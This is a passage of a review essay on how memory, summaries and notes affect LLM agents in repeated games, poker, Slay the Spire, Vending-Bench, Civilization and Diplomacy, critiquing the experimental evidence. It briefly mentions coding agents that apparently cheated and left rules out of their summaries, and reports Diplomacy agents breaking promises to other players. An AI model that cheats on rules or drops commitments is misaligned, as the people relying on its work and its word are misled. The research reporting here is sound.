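| Gemma-3-12B | 51% | 10% | 84% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 29% | 3% | 36% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51% | 7% | 97% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45% | 2% | 88% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 35% | 45% |

In the last column, every model cooperated more than it did with either 2 or 80 real rounds, which suggests that the length of the prompt did not cause the decline. With 40 invented rounds and 40 real ones, Llama-4-Scout's cooperation fell back to 12%.

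The content of the record therefore matters a great deal, but the test doesn't rule out an effect of length. The invented rounds hid real defections and also added false evidence that the partner was trustworthy. Almost any player would cooperate more with someone who had apparently cooperated 78 times in a row. To measure the effect of length alone, an experimenter would have to lengthen the text without changing the evidence in it.

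A second version of the test, in the traveler's dilemma, shows more clearly that the content of the history matters, though some models were much more sensitive to past defections than others. It again used 78 invented rounds, but mixed rounds of mutual cooperation with rounds of mutual defection, in proportions based on the players' real moves. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 42% of its moves when all the invented rounds were cooperative and in 3% when they were mixed. Mistral-7B dropped from 52% to 29%, and Gemma only from 99% to 94%. The two Llama models cooperated almost every time with either record.

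These results suggest that a distorted summary can help players, as the invented rounds did here. Llama-3.3-70B pairs averaged 4.7 points with a true record of 80 rounds, but must have earned close to 10 with a false one, because they cooperated in 97% of their moves. The false record helped because both players read the same flattering history. The forgetful Llama-4-Scout agent's low returns from cooperating with a defector suggest that an agent could lose heavily if it trusted such a record while its opponent knew the truth.

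A shorter record would not necessarily make an agent more forgiving, either. The summary "The opponent has defected in 60 of 80 rounds" is short, but it keeps the kind of evidence that seems to have stopped these agents from cooperating. Liu and colleagues did not test summaries, so it is unknown whether one such sentence would have the same effect as a list of dozens of defections.

They showed that a model can learn to respond differently to the same kind of history. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits in the public goods game. With 80 real rounds in view, fine-tuning raised its cooperation in the trust game from 35% to 100%, although it had not trained on that game. This points to use loss, since the agent received no more information than before. However, 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to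 cooperate. It also played against copies of itself, which would not have punished it for being too trusting.

Liu and colleagues also argue that writing out reasoning makes the problem worse, but their full results are more mixed. With 80 rounds in view, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in 7% of its trust-game moves when it reasoned first and in all of them when it gave only its move. They list this result in a comparison for which they picked the game where reasoning did the most harm for each model. In the public goods game, Gemma cooperated in 53% of its moves with reasoning and in none without it.

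### The same rounds as a table or a narrative

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the choice between two tidy record formats matters. One model each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, 30 times with each format.

One format was a table with a row for each round. Another gave the same facts in sentences, such as "In round 1, you chose Cooperate and the opponent chose Defect", followed by the payoffs. The other two added statistics to the table or the sentences, including each player's cooperation rate and total payoff, and how many times each combination of moves had occurred. The opponent's cooperation rate is the same kind of figure as the "7 of 10" from which a tit-for-tat player could not be recognized, but here the agent could still read the individual rounds.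 All four formats therefore allowed equally good play, so any difference in play between them comes from how the models used them.

Most of the differences were small. The largest gap in cooperation between any two history formats was:

| Model | Largest gap between history formats | Largest gap between persona formats |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.2 points | 75.2 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.7 points | 77.7 points |
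| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.8 points | 36.0 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.0 point | 7.7 points |

Only GPT-5.2's cooperation differed by a statistically significant amount between history formats. It cooperated most with the plain table and least with the plain narrative, which also lowered its payoff by 0.1 points a round. Gemini instead cooperated least with the plain table. Its difference between formats was larger than GPT-5.2's, but varied too much between runs to rule out chance. These results give no evidence that one layout is best for every model.

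The models also played four simple programs: tit-for-tat, a random player, one that always cooperated and one that always defected. In these games, adding statistics to the narrative changed Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate by an average of 11.4 points, compared with 2.3 when it played a copy of itself. The average combines increases against some opponents and decreases against others, so it is not evidence that statistics made Claude play better.

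The small effects and the large ones in the traffic game come from different comparisons. Goodyear and colleagues compared a list of results with a long chat full of the agent's earlier reasoning. Ye and colleagues compared two clean lists of at most ten rounds, and most of their models were newer. The benefit in the traffic game probably came more from removing the conversation than from using a table. Neither study can confirm this, because neither removed only the agent's old replies from the chat.

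The persona was a short set of instructions for the agent to maximize its long-term payoff, look for patterns it could exploit and stay competitive. Ye and colleagues wrote it as plain sentences, a bulleted list or a table. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98% of its moves with the plain-sentence version and in 23% with the bulleted list, although the instructions were nearly identical.

A researcher who compares two kinds of memory therefore has to keep the rest of the prompt exactly the same. If compaction also rewrites an agent's instructions, for example by turning a paragraph about its goals into bullet points, the agent's play could change sharply even if the summary preserves every promise and past move. The researcher might then attribute the change to lost history when the formatting of the instructions caused it.

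### What models know, report and use

All of these experiments judge an agent's understanding by its moves. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, also examined the internal activations of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models always had the full history of the current game, so they lost no information to a summary.

In one set of games, the agent and an opponent repeatedly chose between actions A and B. The opponent followed a fixed strategy, such as choosing A 70% of the time, which the agent had to infer from past moves. The researchers trained a probe, a simple statistical model, to predict the opponent's strategy from the agent's activations just before it chose an action. They also asked the agent what it thought the strategy was. Comparing the probe's prediction and the agent's answer with the actual strategy shows whether the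 activations contain more accurate information than the agent reports.

They did the same for four other hidden facts: the equilibrium of a game, an opponent's card in a simplified form of poker, and two secrets in The Chameleon, a game in which one player doesn't know the secret word and tries to blend in with the others, who do. The probe was more accurate than the model's own answer for all five facts except the secret word, for which the researchers had to use a different and probably weaker method of reading the activations.

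A probe might compute the answer itself instead of finding it in the model. To check this, the researchers trained an equally simple predictor on the moves and payoffs in the prompt. This predictor did little better than chance at finding the equilibrium, so the model must have done some of the computation. But it was nearly as good as the probe at estimating the opponent's strategy, which mostly requires counting moves, so the probe's result there may show only that the model had the counts available. Even so, the model's stated estimate of the strategy was worse than what a simple predictor could recover.

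An agent that keeps notes in words could lose information when it writes them, even if it has plenty of space. For example, a poker agent's notebook entry about an opponent is a verbal report, and any more accurate estimate that existed only in the activations is unavailable to the next call. If the original moves are in the prompt, the model can at least form its estimate again. This is a prediction from Sobotka and colleagues' results, because they did not have agents write notes for later rounds.

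The internal estimates also gave too much weight to the first and most recent observations, and over long games the models' updates strayed further from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence. An agent that writes a note late in a game might therefore describe the opponent's first and latest moves and neglect those in between. A harness can avoid some of these errors by counting the moves itself. A count such as "chose A in 14 of 20 rounds" is also easier to check and update than a description such as "tends to prefer A".

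Even accurate notes would not guarantee good moves. Sobotka and colleagues calculated that in about 95% of games, the agents would have earned more if they had made the best move given the beliefs that the probe found. Use loss was therefore nearly universal, though this figure doesn't measure how many points the agents lost. It occurred partly because the models favored particular action letters regardless of the situation. In the repeated games, the prompt also told them to answer with only a letter, and agents that can reason in writing first might do better.

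The researchers then put beliefs about the game into the prompt, much as a harness would supply a note. Beliefs in the prompt influenced the agents' actions more than the same beliefs did when they remained internal, but they did not consistently raise payoffs. Similarly, the negotiators who received trust scores reached more agreements only when they also got advice on how to use the scores.

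## Experiments on notes that agents write for themselves

In most of the repeated-game experiments, the researchers or ordinary code wrote the record that agents read. An agent that keeps its own notes must decide after each round what to write down, and its later moves depend on that choice. Researchers have tested how much such notes matter by carrying them into new games, taking them away, having another model write them, and deleting single entries.

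### A poker notebook carried into the next session

In Poker Arena, Singla and colleagues gave each agent three layers of memory. The first covers the current hand, and the harness rebuilds it at every decision from the agent's cards, the betting so far and the agent's earlier reasoning about that hand. The second is a 16,000-character notebook that lasts for a session of up to 20 hands. The third lasts across sessions. When it is switched on, each new session's notebook starts as a copy of the last one, and a separate lifetime store is kept as a backup.

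The prompt for updating the notebook tells agents to store profiles of their opponents, ways to exploit them, patterns in their betting and lessons about their own play. A profile might be "nit", for someone who plays very few hands, or "calling station", for someone who rarely folds. The prompt also tells agents not to store chip counts, exact bets or accounts of single hands.

Leaving out chip counts is harmless because the harness prints them at every decision. It also prints some statistics for each player in the current session, such as how often they choose to enter a pot and how often they bet or raise rather than call. The notebook therefore only needs to include what these numbers don't cover, including everything from earlier sessions.

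Leaving individual poker hands out of the notes is riskier, because an agent that later reads "folds to large raises" cannot tell whether it wrote this after two hands or twenty, or how long ago. Repeated rewriting can also distort notes, as it did in the experiments with ARC-AGI puzzles.

To test the effect of old notes, Singla and colleagues had three models play ten sessions of ten hands with notes from an earlier tournament and ten sessions with an empty notebook. They used the same random seeds for both. According to the main text of their paper, the average results in chips per session were:

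| Model | Notes carried over | Empty notebook | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +130.0 | +15.4 | +114.6 | 0.120 |
| Kimi K2 | −64.3 | +45.1 | −109.4 | 0.099 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −53.5 | −11.0 | −42.5 | 0.087 |

Players started each session with 1,000 chips, so these differences are about 4% to 11% of a starting stack. None is statistically significant, and a few sessions produced much of the effect. One session accounts for 500 of the 1,094 chips that separate Kimi's two totals, and three sessions account for 405 of the 425 that separate Claude's.

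The paper is also inconsistent about which condition had the notes. According to the main text, it was the condition in which GPT-5.4 did better, but according to the table of individual sessions, the chart and the description of how the test ran, it was the other one. If the main text is wrong, old notes hurt GPT-5.4 and helped Kimi and Claude, rather than the reverse. The experiment therefore doesn't support even a tentative conclusion about which models benefited from their notes.

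Singla and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4 used its old notes as a starting point, while Kimi relied too much on them and too little on the current game. Even if the main text has the labels right, this explanation is a guess, because they did not compare the notes with how the opponents played.

It is easy to see how a stale label could cost chips. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and the agent bluffs by betting 100 with a hand that will lose if the opponent calls. If the opponent folds with probability $f$, the agent's average gain is

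$$100f - 100(1-f) = 200f - 100$$

Against a player who folds 70% of the time, the bluff earns 40 chips on average. If that player now folds 30% of the time, the same bluff loses 40 on average. An agent that still has "folds to large raises" in its notes may keep bluffing until it has seen enough calls to correct the note, and ten hands give it few chances to see them.

A label can go out of date even if the opponent's character stays the same. In the main tournament, the forced bets rose every five hands, so 1,000 chips were worth 100 big blinds (the larger forced bet) at the start of a session and only 10 in the last five hands. Sensible players play different hands in those two situations. If the ten-hand sessions used the same schedule, they ended before the forced bets got that high, so notes about how opponents played late in a tournament would have been misleading there.

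One hand from the main tournament shows how hard it is to judge a note by its apparent success. Claude held the ace and queen of hearts, and Grok 4 had raised to 300 chips. Claude had written in its notes that Grok folds to a further raise, so it raised to 700, and Grok folded. Singla and colleagues present this as the memory working as intended. But in their record of the betting, GPT-5.4 went all in before Grok folded, so Grok faced much more than Claude's raise and might have folded anyway.

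### Do agents without notes model their opponents?

Another poker experiment compared agents that kept notes with agents that had no notebook. Lin and Hou (2026), in *Readable Minds*, had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 play each other in 20 sessions of up to 100 hands. In half of the sessions, all three could write to a file between hands and read it later. In the other half, the researchers told them not to create or open any files. Half of each group also received advice on poker strategy.

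Lin and Hou rated the agents' models of their opponents on a scale from 0 to 5. Calling someone an "aggressive player" scored 2, predicting what a player's bets meant in a particular situation scored 3, and describing what an opponent believed about the agent scored 5. The highest score in a session averaged about 3 when agents had files, and was 0 in every session without them. Lin and Hou conclude that memory is both necessary and sufficient for this kind of modeling.

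The zeros are much weaker evidence than they seem, because Lin and Hou assigned the levels by reading the memory files. Agents without files would have scored 0 however well they understood their opponents. These agents also received equivalent information about the game through their context windows, so they may still have known about earlier hands.

The agents' play is better evidence that notes had some effect. Among agents given strategy advice, those with files followed a standard chart of which starting hands to play in 67% of their decisions, compared with 79% for those without files. Lin and Hou interpret this as a deliberate departure from standard play to exploit particular opponents. But they acknowledge that the chart is too cautious for a table of three, so departing from it is not clearly good or bad. The instructions also differed, since they allowed one group to write notes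 and banned the other from using files.

Agents also tended to change how they played against an opponent after first labeling that opponent. The average change on a combined measure of raising, bet size and folding was 0.51, compared with 0.27 at arbitrary points in the session for agents without files. But the change was not statistically significant in a paired test.

Lin and Hou checked 56 labels in the agents' notes against the opponents' actual behavior. A label counted as right if it had the direction right, for example if it called a player aggressive who did raise more than the others. The labels were right in 31 cases (55.4%), about what a coin toss would produce. But more emphatic labels tended to describe players whose behavior was more unusual, so the notes contained some information.

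Accuracy may have been low partly because all the players were copies of the same model. They probably differed little in style, and an agent that saw an opponent receive several good hands in a row could have mistaken luck for aggression. Players from different models would give the agents more real differences to record in their notes.

The experiment also does not show whether notes help an agent win, because in each session either all three players had files or none did. A better test would put agents with and without notes in the same session. To compare their understanding of opponents, a researcher could stop the game, ask both kinds of agent what each opponent will do next, and score the answers.

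### Training a separate note-writer

Notes that describe an opponent correctly may still be of little use to the agent reading them. Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Player to Master* with MemoPilot, a model that writes notes for a separate player model. They trained MemoPilot and left the player model unchanged.

MemoPilot reads the record of the latest game $e_t$ and its previous notes $m_{t-1}$, then writes new notes of at most 512 tokens:

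$$m_t = G_\theta(e_t, m_{t-1})$$

The notes contain an analysis of the opponent, current hypotheses with some indication of how certain each one is, and instructions for the next game. The player sees these notes but not the earlier games.

During training, several copies of MemoPilot wrote notes about the same opponent in parallel. The reward for each set of notes was the player's result in the next game, $r_{i,t+1}$, minus the average for the group at that point:

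$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = r_{i,t+1} - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_{j,t+1}$$

Here $G$ is the number of parallel copies. In poker, all copies received the same cards, so good cards did not make one set of notes look better than another. Rewarding notes for all later games instead of only the next one worked much worse, probably because luck in those games obscured which notes had helped.

Cai and colleagues tested the notes in rock-paper-scissors and in limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. A game of rock-paper-scissors had six rounds, and the score was the number of rounds won minus the number lost. In poker, the players swapped seats and replayed the same cards to reduce the effect of luck. Both the player and its opponents ran on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and each opponent had a prompt that told it what strategy to follow. The average results over five games were:

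| What the player read | Rock-paper-scissors (rounds) | Limit hold'em (chips) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about earlier games | 0.43 | −1.36 |
| The full record of earlier games | 0.02 | −1.22 |
| Notes from the same model before training | 0.21 | −0.23 |
| The opponent's true strategy | 0.75 | −0.48 |
| A counter-strategy by experienced human players | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| MemoPilot's notes | 3.28 | 2.03 |

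The player gained surprisingly little from learning the opponent's true strategy. It still lost at poker, and at rock-paper-scissors its wins exceeded its losses by less than one round per game. The player did much better with MemoPilot's notes. After five games against the same opponent, its average score in the next five was 5.22, close to the maximum of 6.

Most of the shortfall in rock-paper-scissors when the player was given its opponent's true strategy therefore appears to be use loss. The player had an accurate description of its opponent but could not turn it into good moves, much like the negotiators who identified the saboteur and still failed to reach agreements. The counter-strategy left less for the player to work out, which may be why it helped more than the description. MemoPilot could also revise its instructions after every game, while the human-written plans stayed the same.

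MemoPilot probably did not succeed mainly by finding odd phrases that happened to influence the player. When another model rewrote its notes in more natural English without changing their meaning, the player still scored 3.12 in rock-paper-scissors and 1.65 in poker. The notes also helped a much larger player, Qwen3-235B-A22B, which scored 3.27 and 1.31 with them.

An important weakness of the comparison with the true strategy is that every opponent, in both training and the tests, was the same model following a prompt. MemoPilot may have learned habits of that model that the strategy descriptions did not mention, which could have given it useful information that the player with the "true" strategy lacked. The test strategies were new to MemoPilot, but a test against other models would better show how much it relied on such habits.

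Cai and colleagues also tested outdated notes. After five games against one opponent, the player faced a different one but kept its old notes. In rock-paper-scissors, it averaged 2.56, compared with 3.28 for a player that started with no notes. In poker, it did better with the old notes, averaging 3.26 chips instead of 2.03. The poker notes probably included some advice that worked against many opponents.

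Frequent changes of opponent did hurt results in poker. The average fell from 2.03 chips against a single opponent to 1.76 when the opponent changed every five games and 1.21 when it changed every two. Cai and colleagues attribute this to a tradeoff. An agent that revises its notes after every surprising game is too sensitive to luck, but one that waits for more evidence keeps wrong notes for longer after an opponent changes.

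### Notes from past games as a separate layer

MemoPilot's notes worked for a player that had not taken part in its training, but other notes may depend more on which player reads them. *AgenticSTS* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Slay the Spire 2, a card game in which a player builds a deck while fighting a series of enemies. A game requires hundreds of decisions, and a bad early card choice can make the player lose a fight much later.

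Their agent plays alone and never reads a transcript of its earlier decisions. For each important decision, the harness builds a new prompt from up to five layers: fixed instructions, the current state and legal moves, the relevant rules, summaries of past games, and strategy guides for that kind of situation. Because the layers are separate, the researchers could remove one without changing the others.

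At the lowest difficulty, the agent won 3 of 10 games with a basic prompt and no stored experience, and 4 of 10 with a fuller prompt. It won 6 of 10 each with guides written by people and guides made by filling in templates. The increase from 3 wins to 6 could easily be due to chance at this sample size ($p \approx 0.37$).

The agent won 6 of 10 games with the human-written guides, whether or not it also had summaries of past games, the layer most similar to an agent's own notes. Its average score was slightly lower with the summaries (82.1 out of 100) than without them (85.5). The summaries may have repeated what the guides covered, or general lessons may have been more useful than accounts of particular games. Ten games per condition are too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

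Cheng and colleagues then gave two other models the guides and summaries developed with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Qwen 3.6 27B's average score rose from 14.6 to 26.9, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell from 41.3 to 33.8. Neither model won any of its five games with or without this material, and five games are too few to be confident about either change. Still, a researcher who tests notes with only one model cannot assume that the notes will help another.

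### Deleting a single belief

Carrying over or removing a whole notebook changes many statements at once, and good ones may cancel out bad ones. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) instead deleted one belief at a time. Their agents built and explored on a simulated island without opponents, so the results are not about strategic play, but the same method could test a poker player's notes or a Diplomacy player's diary.

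The researchers ran 13 Claude Opus 4.7 agents on separate copies of the island for 30 hours, without assigning them a task. Each agent could move, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects. Every hour, the harness cleared the agent's context and reset the island, but kept the agent's files. Each agent recorded events in one file and knowledge and techniques in another.

Afterwards, the agents had an hour for each of four tasks, such as building as many five-block towers as possible. New agents with empty files did the same tasks for comparison. The experienced agents generally did better. For example, 8 of the 13 built more than two towers, compared with 2 of the 13 new agents. Since both groups used the same model weights, any advantage had to come from the files.

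The island starts with only 12 blocks, enough for two towers, but throwing a rock hard enough creates more blocks. Cloos and colleagues took an agent that had recorded this trick, deleted every mention of it from both files, and ran the edited and original versions five times on each task. The average number of towers fell from six to two, while scores on the other three tasks did not change. The drop is unlikely to have come from damaged files or a confused agent, since either should have affected the other tasks too.

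Another agent was among the worst tower builders despite knowing how to make more blocks. Its notes contained the false belief that it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. When the researchers deleted every mention of this belief, the agent's score for building the tallest tower rose by a statistically significant amount. The model, task and abilities were unchanged, so the false belief had been lowering the agent's score.

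Here, the agents' own notes clearly caused the loss. New agents, which had no notes, built towers without difficulty. Two experienced agents built towers only four blocks high, shorter than any new agent's tower.

Accurate notes can also do harm. One agent had noted that a block flies much higher when thrown mid-jump. Deleting the note increased the time the agent needed to throw a block onto the island's highest point from 60 seconds to 19 minutes. But in the task that asked for as many objects as possible on that point, the agent did better without the note, probably because it went back to placing them by hand, which was slower but more reliable. This was use loss, because the note led the agent to use the technique where another method worked better.

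False notes are especially persistent when they discourage the actions that would disprove them. An agent that believes placing blocks does not work will rarely try it. One agent had recorded that it could not place the rock, and discovered the error only when it happened to try again at a different height. The same can happen in poker. If an agent's notes describe an opponent as never bluffing, the agent folds to that player's large bets, and after a fold it usually does not see the opponent's cards. By contrast, a false note that an opponent "folds to large raises" encourages the agent to raise, so the opponent's replies will eventually expose the mistake.

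To apply the method to Poker Arena, researchers would delete one label from Kimi's notebook and replay the same hands many times. If Kimi then stopped making a costly bluff, that would be much stronger evidence that the label led to the bluff than a comparison of whole notebooks could provide.

Cloos and colleagues edited the files of only three agents, which they selected, so the experiment does not show how often false notes cause failures. Researchers also have to find a false belief before they can delete it. That is easier on an island whose physics they can check than in a negotiation, where perhaps nobody knows for certain whether another player is trustworthy.

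### Resource counts

Resource counts are easier to check than beliefs about people, but agents still get them wrong. In Vending-Bench, a test from Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending machine business by ordering stock, setting prices and paying daily fees. A run lasts more than 20 million tokens, far more than the model can read at once.

According to The Decoder, every model had some runs that went badly wrong, often after the agent forgot an order or misread a delivery schedule. In a typical failure, the agent believed that an order had arrived when it had not, and then got stuck in a loop or abandoned the business. Steel.dev, a site that catalogs agent benchmarks, adds that there was no clear relationship between failures and a full context window. The agents also had tools for storing unlimited notes outside the context window.

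These findings make a full context window an unlikely explanation for most of the failures. Memory may still have contributed, since an agent may never have recorded an order in its notes, or may have recorded it and never looked it up. The findings also do not show whether more memory would have helped. The results include models as old as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, and newer agents may forget fewer orders.

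Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the later version adds late and failed deliveries, suppliers who work against the agent, and customers who demand refunds. These events make notes go out of date faster. For example, "40 cans arriving Tuesday" becomes false when the delivery is late. The main score is the agent's bank balance after a simulated year, averaged over five runs, which does not distinguish money lost by forgetting orders from money lost by setting bad prices. Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive version whose final balances have the same limitation, puts several agents in the same market, so they may also need to keep track of one another.

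Software can keep a count more reliably than an agent can in prose. Suppose an agent writes "40 cans in stock" and then sells 12. To keep the note correct, it has to notice the sale, subtract 12 from 40 and replace the old number everywhere it appears. Otherwise, each new summary may copy the 40, and the agent will reorder too late. A program that subtracts every sale when it happens will return 28 even if the agent has forgotten the sale.

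*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents Native Python Object-Oriented Agents* (Furgale, Klingler and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming framework that uses the same idea. The framework stores lasting information in program variables, not only in the conversation, and does exact arithmetic in ordinary code. It can also put the current values of selected variables in the prompt before each call to the model. When the harness summarizes a long history, the original events remain searchable, so the agent can check a number against them.

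| Where the count is | What keeps it up to date | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| In the agent's notes | The agent rewrites it | The agent misses a change or copies an old number |
| In a program the agent can query | Code updates it after each event | The agent does not ask |
| In every prompt | Code updates it and the harness prints it | The agent ignores it or uses it badly |

Code can easily track stock, chips and budgets because every change is a clear event. Promises are harder to track because a model first has to recognize them in the conversation.

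### Missed lookups and unfinished plans

A count that an agent can query is useful only if the agent asks for it. In *CivBench*, Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents did so in 23 games of Civilization VI, an empire-building strategy game that can last 300 turns or more. The agents played against the game's built-in opponents and had 76 tools for reading the game state and making moves. They could see how close a rival was to winning only by calling a particular tool.

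The agents' instructions recommended checking every rival's progress every 20 turns, but the agents did so only every 30 to 75 turns. They lost 20 of the 23 games. In every defeat, a check 20 turns before the end would have revealed that a rival was close to winning, but in 8 of them the agent did not check during those turns. Andrews and colleagues do not claim that checking would have prevented these defeats, since 20 turns may have been too few to stop the rival.

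A missed lookup is a form of use loss, because the agent could have read the information at any time. More space for notes would not fix it. The harness could instead print the rivals' progress every 20 turns, so the agent would not have to remember to ask.

The agents also kept a diary that they could reread later. Every turn, they wrote what had happened, how they compared with their rivals, what they expected and what they planned to do in the next 5 to 10 turns. Andrews and colleagues took 142 specific plans from 13 games and used a language model to judge whether the agent had carried out each one within 10 turns. With half credit for partly completed plans, the scores were 48.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, 63.2% for GPT-5.4 and 65.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. After 20 turns, the agents had not even partly carried out 27.5% of the plans.

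Some of these plans may have stopped making sense. For example, an agent that planned to found a city might have been right to stay home if an enemy army appeared. That explanation is less convincing for "Check victory progress", another plan an agent failed to carry out, because checking takes one tool call and uses no in-game resources.

It is also unclear from the scores whether the agents forgot their plans or remembered them and did something else. A harness could show the agent its unfinished plans every turn and prompt it to carry out, postpone or cancel each one. If agents then completed many more plans, forgetting would be the likely cause. If they canceled most of them with good reasons, the low scores would mostly be due to sensible changes of mind. Andrews and colleagues suggest tracking plans this way but have not yet tested whether it helps.

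## Diplomacy: what the agents were shown and what they did

The Civilization agents that dropped their plans mostly hurt themselves. In Diplomacy, other players often arrange their moves around an agent's plan, so dropping the plan also breaks a promise. Duffy and colleagues describe their Diplomacy harness in enough detail to trace a promise through most of it, and they counted how often four models broke promises. Their prompts and results help show how many of those broken promises could have come from lost information, although the study was not about memory.

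### From a message to an order

In the standard test, a model plays France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open-weight model, until 1925 at the latest. Before each set of movement orders, the players exchange three rounds of messages, all writing at the same time. For example, the model playing France might promise England that its army in Belgium will support an English attack on Holland.

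The harness then prompts the model for a summary, giving it the board, a version of its diary, its goals, its labels for the other powers and the round's messages. The model returns the main outcomes of the talks, its intentions for the coming orders, and updated labels and goals. Its intentions should include any moves it has agreed to "and whether you intend to fulfil them".

A complete summary would therefore contain both the promise about Holland and a private statement of whether France means to keep it. But the prompt makes the model decide whether to keep the promise while it writes the summary. If the promise is missing from the summary, France may have overlooked it or already decided to ignore it. The same problem came up with the coding agents, which may have left rules out of their summaries because they were already cheating.

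France's label for England is too vague to replace the missing promise, and it also changes for reasons other than promises. Nearly all models rated the other powers as more hostile as they gained supply centers; Claude Opus 4 was the exception. Two players can label the same relationship differently. GPT-4o rated the other power lower than that power rated it in more than 40% of its relationships, while Kimi-K2, Grok 4 and DeepSeek matched the other side's rating 60–70% of the time.

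The diary could preserve the promise for longer, but older entries seem to reach the model in condensed form or not at all, since the order prompt has a section for "recent" diary entries and the summary prompt has a slot for a diary summary. The paper does not say how many entries count as recent, and none of the prompts it prints is for condensing the rest.

It is also unclear from the paper whether the model sees the original messages when it chooses its orders. According to the summary prompt, the model will not see the full log, but the context template for orders has a slot called "Messages This Round". The harness may leave this slot empty, fill it with messages from the last of the three rounds, or fill it with messages from all three.

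Whether forgetting could explain the broken promises depends on what the slot held. If it held all the messages, France could still read everything it had promised that season, so forgetting would not explain any promise it broke right away. If the slot was empty, the model's only record of each new promise was what it had written in its summary and diary. A researcher could check by saving the exact text of each order prompt.

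### An agreement from three turns earlier

In one of Duffy and colleagues' case studies, Kimi-K2, playing France, demanded in the fall of 1906 that Italy withdraw its armies from Tyrolia to Trieste and from Venice to Rome. In return, France would move an army from Piedmont to Tuscany and discuss a demilitarized zone in the Alps. France offered Italy a choice between "peace with a secure Italian boot" and war. Italy, played by Devstral-Small, complied with all the demands, but France still invaded in the spring of 1908, a year and a half of game time after the agreement.

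Duffy and colleagues describe this as a betrayal and quote France's diary as evidence of calculated aggression. In the entry, France notes that the army in Tuscany "is positioned to threaten Italy", proposes moving it to Rome and identifies a fleet that could support the move. This shows that France meant to attack, but the part they print does not mention the agreement, so it does not show that France knew it was breaking its word.

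By then, three movement phases had passed since the original message, so the current round's messages could not have included it. The order history does not record agreements, so unless Italy brought the agreement up again, France could see it only if its diary or goals mentioned it. A harness that supplies only the previous turn's dialogue, like the one in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, would also have omitted the original message.

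The agreement had no end date either, so France could have remembered it in full and decided that 18 months of peace were enough. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by adding the 1906 message to the 1908 prompt and rerunning the decision.

In another game, Kimi-K2 played Turkey and seemed to ignore the past behavior of o3, which played Russia. In the fall of 1903, Turkey agreed to give up Constantinople in return for a ceasefire, although it could have defended the city. On the next turn, Russia took Constantinople and moved to capture Ankara. Turkey kept asking Russia for cooperation and lost its last supply center in the fall of 1905.

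Memory loss is a less likely explanation here. The terms of the ceasefire may have disappeared from Turkey's prompt, but the harness printed the board and a history of orders, so Turkey could see that Russia was taking its cities. Duffy and colleagues suggest that Kimi-K2 is aggressive toward weaker models and submissive toward stronger ones. The two games can't establish this, because Kimi-K2 also played from different positions, as a France that dominated Italy in one game and a Turkey already under attack in the other.

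### How often the models broke promises

To measure reliability more systematically, Duffy and colleagues tracked the promises that each of four models made as France in eight games. One copy of GPT-4o searched France's messages for promises and classified each promise as one of four types. If it found several possible promises, the researchers kept the one identified with the most confidence. A second copy then judged whether France's next orders kept the promise.

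On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%, with Qwen3 and Mistral-Small in between. The rates differed even more between types of promise:

| Model | Defense (including non-aggression) | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
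| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

The study compared each promise only with the orders in the same phase, so the 1908 invasion would not count as breaking the 1906 agreement. The rates therefore leave out the promises that the harness was most likely to lose. They may also count promises as broken before France had a chance to keep them. If France promised in the fall to help England the following spring, the judge could mark the promise as broken because the fall orders included no help.

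Kimi-K2 broke a larger share of its promises than Gemini, partly because the two models promised different things. Nearly half of Kimi-K2's promises (47.9%) were to join an attack, compared with a quarter of Gemini's. Weighted by how often Gemini made each type of promise, its overall rate of broken promises is about 34%. If Gemini had made Kimi-K2's mix of promises but broken each type at its own rate, the overall rate would be about 40%. The other 11 points of the gap come from Kimi-K2 breaking each type of promise more often, especially promises of defense and neutrality.

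All four models broke promises of support and joint attack much more often than promises of defense and neutrality. Duffy and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models understood the strategic disadvantages of keeping promises and broke those that would most limit their freedom. But even a player who ignored every promise would produce a similar pattern, because some promises are easier to keep by accident. France must give its army in Belgium one particular order to support England's attack on Holland, but it can stay neutral toward Turkey with almost any order, and early in the game it can hardly reach Turkey. Distance could also explain why models broke more promises to their immediate neighbors.

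The direct audits suggested that summaries are more likely to lose promises of restraint than promises of action. The Diplomacy results do not contradict this, since forgetting a promise of restraint often has no visible effect. For example, France can leave Turkey alone even if it forgets that it promised to, but it will almost always break its promise about Holland if it forgets making it.

Researchers could estimate how often France would keep a promise by chance by comparing its promises from one game with its orders from the same season in another. If France broke 70% of its support promises, but its orders from other games failed to match those promises 95% of the time, the promises would still have had some effect on its play. If the two rates were equal, its support promises would have had no effect.

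### Why support promises are hard to keep

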